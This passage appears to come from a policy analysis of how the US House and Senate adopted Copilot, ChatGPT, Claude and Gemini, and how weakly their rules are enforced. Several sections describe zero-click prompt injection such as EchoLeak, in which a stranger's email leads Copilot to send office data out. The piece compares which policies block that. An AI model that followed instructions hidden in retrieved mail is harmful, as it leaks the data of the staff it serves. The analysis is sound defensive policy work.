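Half the licences were idle, perhaps because staff found Copilot less useful than expected, were unsure of the rules, or preferred something else. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) suggests the last, but its figure covers only the AI spending visible in House records. Those records don't measure use, and they may understate Copilot's share of spending because the House bought the Copilot licences centrally, while offices have paid for ChatGPT out of their own budgets since 2024.

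The pilot overlapped with ChatMate and the three ReLeak routes, which Microsoft closed only after the House extended the deal. There is no public evidence that anyone used these flaws against the House, or that the flaws worked in whichever cloud the House uses. But about 3,000 people there had the affected kind of assistant, and many of them would have had to read mail from strangers for work.

### Several chatbots and few checks

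By August 2026 both chambers had approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House had also approved Claude. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reported the same House list in March.

The Post's reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff and obtained internal policies from both chambers. They concluded that few people understood the rules and that the chambers seldom enforced them. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and a former senior Republican staffer described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as "a free-for-all". In principle, a staff member who breaks the House's rules can lose access to AI tools or be suspended, fired, fined or even imprisoned, but nobody the Post asked knew of any case of formal discipline. The CAO's office said it could not comment on possible enforcement,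 so there may have been undisclosed cases, but those would not deter other staff.

The most visible lapse was more an embarrassment than a security problem. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill whose summary still contained a chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna was unconcerned, and no rule forbade it.

Another case is closer to what worried Szpindor in 2024. A Republican aide exported years of phone contacts and text messages to a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. Nobody outside the office can say how much of that was House data, but the House does not manage the account. If an attacker used a hostile message to extract data from it, the House's security staff would probably have no logs of it.

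Wilson criticises the House partly for being too slow. She told the subcommittee in March 2026 that approval of a new tool can take more than a year, that some applicants never get an answer, and that the AI Center of Excellence, which coordinates AI work for the CAO, had operated without dedicated staff or money. The committee had noted the same lack of staff and money when the CAO created the centre in April 2024. By June 2026 the centre had supported recommendations for 15 AI services. The CAO's cybersecurity staff had rated 90% of the cloud and AI products they approved as moderate risk and 1% as high risk, though the report does not explain the ratings.

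Wilson wants the House to review tools according to their risk, with a faster path for low-risk requests and a full review for tools that need sensitive data. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers. However, one of her examples of low risk is "minor updates to already-authorized platforms", and the attacks through Copilot's code interpreter, itself an addition to an approved product, show how such an update could make an attack possible. The House's 2023 plan to fast-track new AI functions from existing vendors has the same weakness. Before calling an update minor, a reviewer would have to check whether it lets the assistant read something new or send data somewhere new.

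Stricter enforcement would deal with carelessness such as the aide's use of a personal account, but it would not help against EchoLeak, in which the employee breaks no rule and only asks an approved assistant an ordinary question.

### Would the ban have stopped EchoLeak?

The ban would have protected ordinary House staff from EchoLeak, because the attack needs an assistant that reads the victim's mail, and they did not have one. It would have protected them equally well from every later Copilot attack. But staff could not use Copilot at all, and some turned to other tools.

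This protection was a side effect. Szpindor acted about ten months before Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. Microsoft already had Rehberger's report of the one-click Copilot flaw, but no House document suggests that the Office of Cybersecurity knew about it. The guidance does not describe any attack.

The committee's reports of 2023 and 2024 do not mention prompt injection either, nor do its update on the 6,000 licences or the cybersecurity chapter of the CAO's 2026 report. According to that chapter, staff briefings cover threats "associated with AI", but it does not name them. The AI policy is an internal document, so it may contain more detail. The closest public reference is one of the guardrails that the committee drew up after a private meeting with AI experts in March 2024. It calls for continuous monitoring of data "entered into or taken out of the AI system". An official could read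 this as covering the emails that Copilot retrieves, but it more likely refers to data that staff type in.

The House banned Copilot because it sent House data to a cloud the House had not approved. That objection no longer applies once Copilot runs in an approved cloud. The House followed this reasoning consistently, and the committee's update makes it explicit by saying that staff may use sensitive data *because* the service is authorised.

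EchoLeak does not depend on an unapproved cloud, since an attacker's email can misdirect Copilot in an approved one too. Approving the cloud settles who holds the data in normal use, but not what the assistant will do with the data when a stranger's email gives it instructions.

An approved service has some advantages. The House has a contract with the vendor, a central office that knows which tool staff are using, and a better chance of getting logs after an incident. The CAO's staff may also have tested Copilot against hostile emails between June and November 2025 and chosen not to say so, since security offices rarely publish their tests. But outsiders cannot credit the House for unpublished tests, and other legislatures cannot learn from them.

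The House's ordinary email defences look strong, which makes it easier to overlook its exposure to zero-click attacks. In the CAO's monthly phishing simulations, 0.05% of House users clicked, compared with an average of 6.1% at other government agencies, but a low click rate is no help against a message that works without a click. The House's mail system received 182 million messages in the first half of 2026 and blocked 51 million. Staff removed another 86,754 malicious messages after delivery, about 480 a day. Most were presumably ordinary phishing, and removing them quickly is usually good enough because few people will have clicked. A message written for Copilot could do its damage before it was removed, if the recipient happened to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message.

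### The Senate's limit on access

In the Senate, by contrast, the office of the Sergeant at Arms approved three chatbots for use "with Senate data" in March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use in the Senate*. All Senate employees could use Microsoft Copilot Chat, and each could also have a licence for either Gemini Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise.

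The Senate does not allow tools that can independently reach its internal drives, email or Teams chats, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026). FedScoop, citing the memo, reports that Copilot is already integrated into the Senate's Microsoft 365 environment. Both accounts can be true if Copilot Chat runs there without being able to search the user's mailbox, but neither describes the settings.

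The table compares how the three policies deal with three ways of losing data. The Senate column assumes that Chen's summary is accurate.

| How data could leave | House ban, 2024 | House pilot, from 2025 | Senate policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff type sensitive text into a chatbot whose cloud the chamber has not approved | Blocked for Copilot on House Windows devices | Less likely, because staff have an approved tool | Less likely, because staff have an approved tool |
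| An unread email makes the assistant send out office data | Blocked, because there is no assistant | **Possible** | Blocked, because the assistant cannot read the mailbox |
| Staff export data to a personal account | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The Senate's policy removes the step EchoLeak depended on most, the assistant's own search of the mailbox. The protection is incomplete, because a staff member can still paste a hostile email into the chatbot and ask for a summary, and the instructions in it will then reach the model. But the staff member has to pick out that email, and the attacker can get only what is already in the chat, not the mailbox.

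No source says that the Senate chose this limit because of prompt injection. Chen presents the limit as the reason staff cannot use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can act on files by themselves. Like the House's ban, it may protect against EchoLeak by accident. Unlike the ban, it would not become obsolete with a new data centre or a government contract, because it restricts what the tool can read rather than where the tool runs.

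It also prevents Senate staff from asking an assistant to find last month's exchange with an agency or summarise the overnight mail, the jobs the House bought Copilot for. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*, points to another drawback, that senators are debating how to regulate AI systems their own offices are not allowed to use. House officials gave the Post a similar argument for moving quickly, saying that Congress cannot oversee an executive branch that has better tools.
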